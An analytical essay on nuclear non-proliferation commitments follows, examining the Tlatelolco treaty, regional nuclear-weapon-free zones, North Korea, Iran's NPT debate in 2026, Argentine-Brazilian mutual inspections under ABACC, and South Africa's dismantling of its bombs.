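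Serrano defends the treaty by arguing that its looseness kept both countries involved. She acknowledges that some observers called it "suboptimal" and that the critics were hard to answer in its early years. But she argues that Argentina and Brazil chose partial commitments over an obligation they would very probably have ignored later. OPANAL gave the region a channel for diplomatic pressure, and openly defying the rule became harder as more states joined. Both governments also said they preferred this treaty to the NPT, which they rejected as discriminatory because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. When they were ready to renounce the bomb, they could join this treaty without giving up that objection.

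Modest changes were enough to bring Argentina, Brazil and Chile fully into the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The 1992 amendments, which the three states had proposed, kept members' reports confidential and gave the IAEA sole authority over special inspections. Previously, OPANAL's five-member council could have ordered one at a rival's request. According to OPANAL, none of the changes altered the treaty's basic principles. Argentina and Chile, which had nearly gone to war in 1978, both became full members on 18 January 1994, and Brazil followed four months later. Cuba, which had said it would join only if those three did, signed in 1995.

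Serrano's argument rests on a guess about what a stricter treaty would have done, and some evidence supports it. In 1973 the members adopted the more demanding safeguards used under the NPT. Argentina and Brazil objected, and she counts this among the main reasons they held back from full commitment. They would probably not have signed in 1967 if the treaty had bound every signatory at once and clearly banned all nuclear explosives.

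It is harder to show that the looser treaty changed what they did. Serrano cites no official who wanted a bomb and gave it up because of Tlatelolco, the kind of evidence that was most persuasive in the previous section. She suggests that both countries genuinely feared breaking the rule openly, but grants that their limited participation could also have been an attempt to appease their neighbours and the United States. She explains the change around 1990 largely by outside events. After the 1991 Gulf War, foreign governments put more pressure on countries with suspicious nuclear programmes and restricted their access to advanced technology. Both countries' economies had also come to depend more on the United States.

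Argentina and Brazil's objection to the NPT also proved weaker than it had sounded, since Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. If the regional treaty had not existed, they might have joined the NPT a little sooner, or they might have found joining too humiliating without a regional step first.

So the treaty did not restrain the two countries for which restraint mattered. It probably made it easier for them to renounce nuclear weapons later, but there is little sign that it caused them to do so.

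The case also shows a drawback of committing early that is missing from the arguments in the first section. Serrano observes that OPANAL never developed a serious inspection system of its own because nobody in the region posed a real nuclear threat. Countries that negotiate before any of them poses a threat will see little reason to pay for inspectors. By the time they need inspectors, the country that most needs inspecting may be able to refuse them.

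### The later zones

Four other inhabited regions have since adopted nuclear-weapon-free zones, under treaties that avoid Tlatelolco's two main weaknesses. All four ban nuclear explosive devices, whatever their stated purpose. Three took effect after a fixed number of ratifications, so no single country could hold up the rest. The Central Asian treaty needed all five signatories, but they ratified it within about two years. The terms of these treaties are stronger, but have any of their members been both able and tempted to build a bomb?

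The South Pacific's treaty opened for signature in 1985 and took effect the next year. Australia is the closest case among its members. It had uranium, research reactors and experience of enrichment research, and some of its leaders had wanted a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s. But by 1985 it had belonged to the NPT for twelve years and relied on American protection. The treaty has therefore added little restraint on Australia, though that could change if the alliance broke down.

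The Southeast Asian treaty of 1995 has been tested even less. None of its members has a plant that could make bomb material. Around 2010, defectors accused Myanmar's military government of seeking a weapon, but outside experts never confirmed the claim, and the country was in any case far from being able to build one.

The African cases are harder. South Africa had built nuclear weapons but dismantled them before joining the zone. Libya signed the African treaty in April 1996 and soon afterwards began buying enrichment equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Neither its signature nor its membership of the NPT, which dated from 1975, restrained it. Libya gave up the programme in 2003 under American and British pressure, before it could make bomb material, and ratified the African treaty in 2005. The treaty took effect only in 2009, so Libya never broke it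 while bound by it. Egypt, whose neighbour Israel has nuclear weapons, signed in 1996 but has not ratified, so it appears committed without being bound, as Brazil did before 1994.

Kazakhstan had more than a thousand Soviet warheads on its soil when it became independent in 1991, although Moscow kept control of them. The last had gone to Russia by 1995, eleven years before Kazakhstan and four other states signed the Central Asian treaty. None of the five has since had an obvious reason to want a bomb.

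No member of these four zones seems to have had both the capability and a strong motive to build nuclear weapons while bound by its regional treaty, so none of these treaties has yet been seriously tested.

### North Korea

The clearest failure occurred under the NPT itself. North Korea joined in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. Around then, North Korea was starting up a small reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium, but it had not finished the plant needed to extract the plutonium, so its promise was only barely an early commitment. The NPT gave it eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but it delayed until 1992.

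In January 1992 the two Koreas also signed a joint declaration renouncing nuclear weapons. It was stricter than the NPT in one respect, because each side promised not to have plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. But the North was renouncing a capability it already had, since its extraction plant was partly working. The two governments never agreed on how to inspect each other.

IAEA inspectors arrived that year and soon found signs that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. In March 1993, after the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors.

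That deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused the North of secretly working on enrichment. The fuel shipments stopped, and in January 2003 North Korea again announced its exit, arguing that it needed only one more day's notice to complete the withdrawal it had begun ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The NPT was of some use in North Korea's case. Without inspectors, other governments would have known much less about the plutonium, and the treaty's notice period for withdrawal gave them time to bargain. But the eight-year freeze came from a separate deal that rewarded North Korea for holding back. By January 2003 the oil shipments under that deal had stopped and the country had little trade to lose, so it had less to lose by leaving the treaty. The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq, which gave North Korea more reason to want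 a bomb.

The NPT has the clean record that CSIS cites partly because North Korea left the treaty before its first nuclear test. The record is also clean only if American intelligence was wrong to suspect that North Korea had already made one or two weapons in the 1990s, when it was still in the treaty.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran is a purer case of early commitment. It ratified the NPT in 1970, under the Shah, when its main nuclear facility was a US-supplied research reactor. It has since enriched uranium to near weapons grade, and in 2026 two nuclear-armed countries went to war with it. Melnikova (2026) notes in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* that if Iran left the treaty, it would be only the second country to do so, after North Korea.

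The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, but they did not reach a final agreement within the sixty days set aside for it. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that any decision on leaving the NPT would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). By 1 November he was suggesting that Iran could leave if the attacks resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

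Pressure to leave the treaty grew during November. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints and oversees the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity". Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press report, explains that the security council would decide on withdrawal and the supreme leader would have the final say. Members of parliament had several withdrawal bills ready by 23 November and were waiting for that decision, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). The same day, the foreign ministry said Iran had not decided to leave, as RT's *МИД Ирана* (2026) reported.

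Iran was still relying on the NPT in early December. Its mission in Vienna argued that neither the NPT nor any other binding agreement limits enrichment to 3%, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran bases its claim to enrich on the treaty's guarantee of peaceful nuclear energy, so it would lose one of its main legal arguments if it left.

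In September Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that Iran should leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once it has a nuclear weapon, because merely announcing or debating an exit could do the country further harm. *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), from the Egyptian news site Vetogate, reports his remarks. Ardestani was not speaking for the government, and he added that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. But his reasoning shows how the harm from leaving a treaty can delay a departure without preventing a bomb, since a government that wants a weapon and fears the response to announcing its exit has reason to build the weapon in secret first.

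That makes inspections more important than formal membership, and Iran has cut them back severely. In October the IAEA's head told the Security Council that the agency could not verify Iran's nuclear material. In November Iran's foreign ministry said that the country remained committed to the NPT but could not cooperate normally with the IAEA while its facilities were under threat. *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, states that the Bushehr power plant was the only facility still open to inspectors.

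Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, told Al Jazeera that Iran sees the restrictions as a matter of security and not necessarily as a rejection of its obligations. Iranian officials fear that information from inspections would reach the United States and Israel and help them choose targets. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group sees the visits to Bushehr as a gesture that concedes little and lets Iran keep access to its more sensitive underground sites as leverage. Both may be right, but in either case other countries can no longer confirm that Iran is keeping the promise it made in 1970.

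It is also unclear how much of Iran's restraint was due to the NPT. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader killed during the war, had declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam, and Rezaei said in September that Iran still honoured his decree. The bombing may have left Iran less able to build a weapon even as it strengthened the motive. Any sign that Iran was rushing to build one could also bring another attack, whether or not it remained in the treaty.

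## Why did Argentina and Brazil agree to inspect each other, and has it lasted?

Since 1991 Argentina and Brazil have sent engineers into each other's nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to a bomb. They agreed to this before either had built a weapon but after both had learned to enrich uranium, so it was not an early commitment. Two similar proposals had failed in the 1970s, when neither country could enrich uranium and each would have given up less by agreeing.

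### Why the first proposals failed

Argentina and Brazil spent most of the 1970s quarrelling over water. Brazil and Paraguay were planning the Itaipu dam on the Paraná river, and Argentina feared that it would leave too little water for another dam downstream. In a 1974 memorandum, Brazil's foreign minister told President Ernesto Geisel that nuclear cooperation with Argentina would have technical and political benefits. Geisel wrote on it that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled their "pending issues", including Itaipu. His note appears in *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany.

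West Germany was then negotiating to sell Brazil eight reactors and the technology to make their fuel. India had just exploded a nuclear device it called "peaceful", and other governments worried that such a sale might lead to nuclear weapons. To reassure them, the West German diplomat Werner Ungerer suggested a South American inspection body called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Brazil was not convinced, and in 1976 it accepted IAEA safeguards instead, but only on facilities that came out of the German deal.

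In 1977 Paul Findley, an American congressman, proposed in Buenos Aires and Brasília that Argentina and Brazil each renounce nuclear explosives and let the other inspect its facilities, without having to join the NPT or the regional treaty. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the plan, partly because it might reassure Canada, an important supplier that had tightened its rules after India's nuclear test. Brazil dismissed it as a private initiative, and the Carter administration was also sceptical.

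These failures count against the argument that promises are easiest to get early. The river dispute explains much of Brazil's reluctance. But Brazil also expected a great deal from nuclear technology in 1974, and it may have wanted to keep its options open until it knew what the technology was worth. By 1990 it had a better idea, because the enrichment method it had bought from West Germany had proved uncompetitive. Its economy was also in crisis.

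In the worked example in the first section, a party becomes less willing to sign as a large gain from defecting becomes more likely. In Brazil's case the likely gain seems to have shrunk, so it grew more willing to sign even as its capability increased. Ignorance about the future can therefore discourage an early promise as well as encourage it, because a government that doesn't know what a technology will be worth may decide it is safest to promise nothing.

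### From a river treaty to shared secrets

Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the river dispute in October 1979 by agreeing on water levels that would let both dams go ahead. Seven months later, General João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina in more than four decades. In Buenos Aires, he and General Jorge Videla, who governed Argentina, agreed that their countries would exchange nuclear information and materials. But Dunlap (2022) notes in *ABACC to the future* that neither country gave up the option of a weapon, and that both military governments were speeding up their nuclear programmes.

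Argentina and Brazil both resented the restrictions that the United States and other suppliers had begun to place on exports of nuclear technology. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) draws on newly declassified documents and a three-day group interview with the negotiators. Spektor found that the two governments hoped a common front would protect their programmes from foreign pressure.

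The Falklands War of 1982 brought Argentina and Brazil closer. Brazil stayed officially neutral but handled Argentina's consular business in Britain and made it harder for British warships to refuel on its coast. After a British nuclear-powered submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, the Argentine and Brazilian armed forces began to worry more about powers from outside the continent. By 1984 Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy.

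In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium, at a plant it had secretly built at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. It told Brazil before the public. Brazil did the same in 1987, when President José Sarney wrote personally to his Argentine counterpart, Raúl Alfonsín, before announcing that Brazil could also enrich uranium. Making enriched uranium is usually the hardest part of building a uranium bomb, so from then on both countries openly had the latent capability to build one.

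Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and in April 1988 Alfonsín toured Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó, in the state of São Paulo. The visits showed that elected civilians could open sites that the armed forces and nuclear scientists had kept closed. Sarney made his visit over the objections of some officers. The tours couldn't establish how much uranium the plants had produced, but specialists from both countries were meeting every month in a working group to design a common way of accounting for nuclear material.

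### Cachimbo and the agreement of 1991

Brazil kept one site secret: Serra do Cachimbo, a remote base in the Amazon where the military had prepared a shaft for a nuclear test. Brazil's army, navy and air force had been running nuclear projects without international inspection, in what Brazilians called the parallel programme. News of the shaft came out in late 1986 and early 1987, but the government kept denying it until 1990. Argentina knew about the site and chose not to let it disrupt the talks, a policy its officials described to Spektor as "strategic patience".

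Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, went to Cachimbo that September and threw a spadeful of lime into the shaft, as people once did to cover the smell of corpses. He ended the secret programme except for the navy's work on a nuclear-powered submarine, which continued under civilian oversight and safeguards.

Collor and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, announced late that year that a new organisation would run the inspections. This surprised the specialists, who had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants directly. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who took part, recalled that the plan changed because the two governments could quickly end up quarrelling if Argentine officials found something odd in a Brazilian plant. An independent body could look into it first.

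The presidents' agreement, signed in Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991, created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The two countries also gave up nuclear explosives of every kind, which settled the question the Tlatelolco treaty had left open. In December they signed another agreement, with ABACC and the IAEA, that let the IAEA's own inspectors into all their nuclear facilities. By then, Argentina had been able to enrich uranium for at least eight years and Brazil for at least four.

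### How the inspections work

Each plant keeps records of the nuclear material it holds, receives and sends out. It reports these to its country's nuclear authority, which passes them to ABACC, and ABACC passes them to the IAEA. ABACC then sends inspectors to compare the records with the material at the plant. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants, and vice versa. Most inspectors have jobs in their own country's nuclear industry and work for ABACC only during missions.

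The basic check is arithmetic:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock.

In an invented example, a plant starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 2,050 kg left, but the inspectors measure 2,046 kg. If their measurements are typically off by about 3 kg, a gap of 4 kg is unremarkable, but one of 20 kg would need an explanation.

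An enrichment plant could hold the right amount of uranium and still have enriched some of it far beyond the declared level, so inspectors measure the material's enrichment as well as its weight, and take samples for analysis. They use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. ABACC has no laboratories of its own, so a sample from Brazil may go to an Argentine laboratory, or the other way round.

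IAEA inspectors check the same plants alongside ABACC and reach their own conclusions. This matters because the two nuclear industries might be tempted to cover for each other. When the rapprochement began, some American and European observers feared that Argentina and Brazil would build a bomb together. According to Marzo, IAEA inspectors at first doubted that ABACC could do serious technical work, and it took about three years to persuade them.

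ABACC is small for the job it does. Dunlap puts its budget at about $5 million a year, which the two governments split equally. It covers 77 facilities, 51 in Argentina and 26 in Brazil, at roughly $65,000 a year each. In 2020 its inspectors carried out 114 inspections and 70 visits to check plant designs, took 650 measurements that left the material intact, and collected 34 samples. A commission with two members from each country oversees the work.

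Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that their inspectors have an advantage over the IAEA's because they work with the same kinds of equipment at home and understand what they see. Brazil and Argentina also had a diplomatic reason to want their own agency. A former Brazilian naval officer compared it to cotton wool between two crystals, because it let outsiders check the programmes while easing Brazilian fears of industrial espionage.

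### Were the two countries afraid of each other?

Spektor finds that scholars disagree about whether Argentina and Brazil were close to a nuclear arms race before their 1991 agreement. If they were, the agreement was a remarkable act of restraint, but if neither country much wanted a bomb, it mainly let them prove that they didn't.

João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan describe a real rivalry in which each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other. In their account, the two countries cooperated because Argentina could no longer keep up with Brazil. Argentina nearly went to war with Chile in 1978, lost a war to Britain in 1982 and ran short of money for its nuclear programme. It then tried to tie a stronger Brazil into agreements while it still could. This resembles the problem Fearon described between declining and rising states.

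James Doyle, John Redick and others think Argentina and Brazil never feared each other that much. The armed forces distrusted each other and drew up plans for war, but neither country faced an imminent threat. Both were more annoyed by American pressure than afraid of each other, and their scientists had trained together abroad and knew each other well.

Spektor's evidence mostly supports Doyle and Redick. He found no compelling sign that Brazil's leaders held back for fear of provoking Argentina, or that they found Argentina's nuclear progress alarming enough to need a response. Some senior Brazilians thought Argentina might one day build a nuclear explosive, but the documents show little urgency about it. Argentina's calm about Brazil's test shaft at Cachimbo is perhaps the best evidence, because a frightened government is unlikely to have ignored it.

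Documents on Brazil's secret programme are scarce, and the people Spektor interviewed had built the cooperation themselves, so they may have remembered it as smoother than it was. The CIA judged at the time that both countries had major incentives to build weapons. In 1985 a former Brazilian military minister said Brazil would have its first bomb by 1990, and Argentina's government took such talk seriously enough to propose a new inspection scheme the following year.

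Cachimbo is also hard to explain if Brazil wanted only reactor fuel, which doesn't need underground testing. Spektor argues that each armed service ran its own projects and competed for money. Some officers wanted a bomb eventually, but they never won the argument, and the navy, which wanted submarines and opposed a weapon, took control of most of the programme. Silva and Kawaguti (2026), in *Bomba, urânio e submarino nuclear*, state flatly that Brazil ran a secret project to build a bomb from the 1970s. Spektor's evidence supports a weaker claim, that part of the armed forces wanted the option of building a bomb and no government decided to build one.

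ABACC may have kept mild suspicion between Argentina and Brazil from growing, but it probably wasn't holding back two governments eager for weapons. In the 1970s each country's advances in nuclear technology had tended to push the other to make its own. Once inspectors could report what the neighbour was doing, neither government had to plan for the worst. Spektor thinks the arrangements have managed suspicion without removing it, and that the relationship could at times have become much less friendly.

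### Did democracy make the difference?

Many accounts credit the return of elected government, since the inspections began only after the generals had left power. The dates complicate this.

| Year | Step | Argentina's government | Brazil's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | River settlement | Military | Military |
| 1980 | Nuclear cooperation agreement | Military | Military |
| 1983 | Argentina announces enrichment, after telling Brazil | Military | Military |
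| 1985 | Joint declaration on peaceful nuclear policy | Elected | Civilian |
| 1987 | Brazil announces enrichment; Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu | Elected | Civilian |
| 1988 | Alfonsín visits Iperó | Elected | Civilian |
| 1990 | Collor closes the Cachimbo shaft | Elected | Elected |
| 1991 | Agreement creating ABACC | Elected | Elected |

Military rulers settled the river dispute, signed the first nuclear agreement and began telling each other about breakthroughs in advance. Spektor concludes that closer cooperation came before civilian rule in both countries. Democracy therefore can't explain why the cooperation started.

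Elected leaders took the steps that limited what the two countries could do. Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections in 1985, within weeks of Sarney taking office. But Sarney had come to power through a vote in Congress, after the president-elect died, and the Brazilian armed forces were still strong enough to hold him back. The inspections had to wait for Collor, Brazil's first directly elected president after the dictatorship.

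Even so, elected leaders had motives that had little to do with democracy. Alfonsín wanted inspections partly to protect Argentina's nuclear programme from foreign suspicion, much as the generals had hoped cooperation would. Both economies were collapsing, and nuclear programmes were expensive and put off foreign investors. Collor and Menem had each won office promising to control inflation. Elections, debt and the end of the Cold War arrived together, and there are only two countries to compare, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Most plausibly, civilian rule made it possible to open the armed forces' secret sites, and the economic crisis gave leaders enough reason to do it.

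### Brazil's reservations

Both countries have kept the agreement for 35 years, with enrichment plants running for much of that time. Brazil's 1988 constitution also limits nuclear activity on its territory to peaceful purposes and requires Congress to approve it. But Brazil has never been entirely comfortable with the rules it accepted.

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva criticised the NPT to a military audience while running for president in 2002. After he won, Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende and let inspectors in, but hid the centrifuges, saying it feared industrial espionage. In 2004 his science minister said Brazil should learn how to build a nuclear weapon, and lost his job. José Alencar, the vice-president, stayed in office after later praising the deterrent value of nuclear weapons more than once.

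The longest-running dispute is over the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access to sites. ABACC's accounts can show whether material is missing from a declared plant, but they are much less useful for finding a secret one. The protocol is meant to close that gap. Brazil has refused to sign it, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further commitments until the nuclear powers made real progress towards disarming.

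Argentina has not signed the protocol either. In 2011 the main exporters of nuclear technology accepted the two countries' agreement with ABACC and the IAEA as a provisional substitute for it. This rewarded years of mutual inspection, but it also weakened the pressure to accept anything stricter. Some Argentines fear that signing would make ABACC redundant and that they would lose their best means of monitoring Brazil's programme.

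Submarine fuel poses a more immediate problem. Inspectors can't visit a reactor on a submerged submarine, and navies don't like to reveal how their reactors work. The agreement with the IAEA allows special procedures for nuclear material in submarines, and in 2022 Brazil opened talks with the agency about what these should be. The procedures will have to let inspectors confirm that fuel leaving a plant goes into the submarine and later comes back. ABACC already inspects the navy's facilities on land, which should help. But if the rules for the fuel are loose, a less trustworthy country could later demand the same terms.

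In 2026, Brazil still held that other countries should not attach conditions to the right to peaceful nuclear energy. At that year's NPT review conference, the Delegation of Brazil's *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) described that right as "neither conditional nor derivative". Brazil can hold this view without wanting a bomb, but the view leaves less room for the extra checks that would prove Brazil doesn't want one.

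Argentine officials thought Brazil was unlikely to leave ABACC, according to a 2009 American diplomatic cable that Spektor quotes. If Brazil did leave or develop a weapon, they said, Argentina would show off its own nuclear technology, perhaps with a nuclear-powered icebreaker, but would not build a bomb. This makes an arms race seem less likely, but it also suggests that the threat of an Argentine bomb gives Brazil little additional reason to stay.

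### A call for a bomb in the 2026 election

In September 2025 Alexandre Silveira, Brazil's minister of mines and energy, said the country should invest more in nuclear energy for its defence. Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*, citing a Brazilian newspaper, reports him saying that Brazil might one day need nuclear weapons. But a fact-check, O Popular's *Constituição brasileira não permite construção de bomba nuclear*, found that a video had taken his words out of context to claim that Brazil was planning a bomb. Days later his ministry said nuclear energy in Brazil could have only peaceful purposes, according to the defence news site Zona Militar.

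Renan Santos, a presidential candidate from the small Missão party, was much more direct, saying in a television interview on 26 August 2026 that Brazil needed nuclear weapons to protect its territory and rare earths, and to sit at the table with the great powers. Penteado and Moreira (2026), in *Renan defende arma nuclear por "soberania" e contra "cobiça" sobre o Brasil*, report that he did not mind breaking the country's commitments to ABACC and the NPT. The constitution would also be an obstacle. Terra's *O Brasil tem bomba nuclear?* (2026) mentions a constitutional amendment, filed in 2025, that seeks to revoke Brazil's non-proliferation agreements, but an amendment needs three-fifths of both houses of Congress.

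Renan Santos is not the first Brazilian politician to propose building a bomb. Enéas Carneiro, a doctor who founded a nationalist party, called for one when he ran for president in the 1990s, and never came close to winning. *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (Gallas, 2026) quotes the historian Carlo Patti, who says Brazil has no nuclear weapons because it has never faced a serious foreign threat and so doesn't need them. Santos said that Brazil could not have such weapons within the next ten years. If both men are right, Brazil has had neither a serious threat nor the ability to build a weapon soon, so its promise has not had a real test.

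The sense of threat may be changing. In 2026 the United States classified Brazil's two largest criminal factions as terrorist organisations, and the Brazilian government feared that military intervention might follow, according to RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026). President Lula responded by visiting the navy's nuclear centre at Iperó in August. He promised to finish the submarine and to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, as the constitution requires, and said that speeches alone do not give a country sovereignty. For a government that fears a much stronger navy, the submarine offers some deterrence without breaking its commitment to peaceful use.

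Santos came fourth in the first round on 4 October, with 2.24% of the vote, according to Europa Press' *El ultra Renan Santos, cuarto más votado en la primera vuelta presidencial* (2026). He was the only candidate who explicitly proposed nuclear weapons, so his small share suggests that few voters made a bomb their priority, but it doesn't show how many would accept one. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.78% to 48.22% over Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of a former president, according to Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026). Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, as PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reported.

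The election changed none of Brazil's nuclear commitments. Lula is due to begin his new term on 5 January 2027, with the submarine still unfinished. For the moment, the United States worries Brazil more than Argentina has at any time in the past forty years. ABACC was designed to reassure Brazil and Argentina about each other, and its inspectors cannot make Brazil feel safer from the United States.

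## What does South Africa's disarmament show?

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, took them apart in secret, and only then joined the NPT, in July 1991. It did not commit early, since it was renouncing something it had already done. But by 1990 it had little use for the bombs, so its incentive to defect was weak even though it had the capability. The government used that moment to make going back harder.

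### Six bombs and part of a seventh

The programme grew out of research into nuclear explosives for mining, which a minister approved in 1971. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster authorised an explosive device and a test site in the Kalahari. Officials later disagreed about when the aim became military. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, dated the change to 1974 in his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the official change at about 1977. By then Cuban troops were building up in Angola, and the government, isolated largely because of apartheid, expected no outside help if Soviet allies attacked.

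In April 1978 the government adopted a three-step plan. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny having a bomb. If an attack threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States or other powers, hoping they would intervene. If they didn't, it would announce that it had a bomb or set one off underground. According to Stumpf, the government never got past the first step and never planned to use a bomb in battle.

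Many in the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, thought the government would have used the bombs on black Africans to stay in power. Lewis's *Revisiting South Africa's Bomb* draws on a later South African history to show that the armed forces meant to deliver the weapons by guided glide bomb and eventually by missile. This doesn't settle whether the government would have used them, because Armscor, the state arms company that made most of the bombs, believed that Western governments would ignore a device no aircraft could drop, so even a bluff needed a usable weapon.

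David Albright's 1994 account for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, draws on interviews with people who had worked on the bombs. He later co-wrote a history, *Revisiting South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Stricker, 2016). The 1994 account describes a small and careful operation, with a weapons workforce that never exceeded about 300. Each bomb weighed about a tonne, held roughly 55 kg of highly enriched uranium, and would have had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, about that of the Hiroshima bomb. Stumpf put the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates.

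Foreign pressure stopped a nuclear test but not the weapons programme. In August 1977 Soviet intelligence spotted the Kalahari test site and alerted the United States, and France warned of "grave consequences" for relations. South Africa abandoned the site that month but still completed its first bomb in November 1979.

### Dismantling in secret

De Klerk took office in September 1989 and quickly asked for a plan to dismantle everything. He approved it in principle that November, and the plant that made uranium for the bombs shut down on 1 February 1990. He gave the written order to destroy the weapons on 26 February. From July, technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the cores, and sent the uranium by night to the Atomic Energy Corporation. Armscor posted guards along the road at first, but withdrew them when nearby residents began asking questions.

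The last uranium arrived in the early hours of 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT eight weeks earlier, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until 16 September. By then, workers had stripped the uranium workshop, removing walls and breaking up the concrete floor. An Armscor official told Albright that they wanted it clean enough for the government to deny that the programme had ever existed.

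The NPT required South Africa to declare only the nuclear material and facilities it had when its safeguards agreement took effect, so it did not have to disclose a weapons programme that had already ended. But the ANC and the press kept asking about the uranium, and De Klerk complained that the allegations were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign". On 24 March 1993 he told parliament about the six bombs and invited inspectors to see the sites and records. A chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) shows that he had ordered the destruction of the weapons documents a week earlier, and that officials had finished destroying them the day before he spoke.

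Shredding the designs, which made the bomb harder to rebuild, also made de Klerk's account of the program harder to check. The ANC demanded to know what had happened to "every gram" of the weapons-grade uranium, according to Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*.

### Counting uranium fifteen years later

Inspectors had been working on that question since November 1991. They could weigh the uranium South Africa declared, but they also had to find out whether the plant had made more. Uranium contains a small share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment only moves it around. So over the plant's lifetime,

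uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in leftovers + losses.

The leftovers, called depleted uranium, caused the trouble. Stumpf says they filled more than 270 cylinders and held far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did. The plant had never measured the leftovers accurately because they were worth little.

In a hypothetical example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kg of uranium-235, and makes 300 kg of product enriched to 90%, which contains 270 kg. The other 441 kg should be in the leftover uranium, at a concentration of 0.44%. If the plant misjudged that concentration by 0.05 percentage points, about 50 kg of uranium-235 would appear to be missing or surplus, as much as one South African bomb contained.

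The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an apparent discrepancy. To resolve it, inspectors also calculated how much the plant could have produced. They checked thousands of operating records to see which stages were running, when the plant had broken down and, from 1980 on, how much electricity it had used. Safeguards rules require plants to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. By September 1993 the discrepancy had shrunk to the level of normal measurement error. The IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. A separate audit found that all the uranium supplied for bombs had come back.

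This is good evidence, but it can't rule out a small hidden stock. South African History Online notes that some independent researchers still doubt whether the government disclosed all the highly enriched uranium it had produced.

Inspectors learned less from visiting buildings while the government was still keeping its bomb program secret. In 1992 they entered a corrugated metal building in the Kalahari, which officials said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. It was almost certainly the shed that Armscor had put up over a test shaft in 1987. Inspectors also asked to see Building 5000 because of a tip from Western intelligence. Officials showed it to them and described it as a general-purpose research facility. Scientists had tested the first bomb's uranium there, but the inspectors could not confirm the building's purpose until after de Klerk's speech. They later watched workers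 plug the test shafts with sand and concrete.

North Korea's dispute with inspectors over its past production went much worse, reaching a crisis the same month de Klerk opened South Africa's files. The difference had little to do with the inspectors' methods, because reconstructing past production depends on the government wanting to be believed.

### Why did de Klerk give up the bombs?

De Klerk said he disarmed mainly because the threat had ended. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba had agreed that 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola, and by the end of 1989 the Cold War was ending. Stumpf agrees that the bombs had become superfluous. For *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) interviewed dozens of people involved in nuclear policy and found that the timing of the main decisions fits this account. But he thinks the threat only weakly explains the programme,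 because it had always been remote and the bombs would have been of limited use against it.

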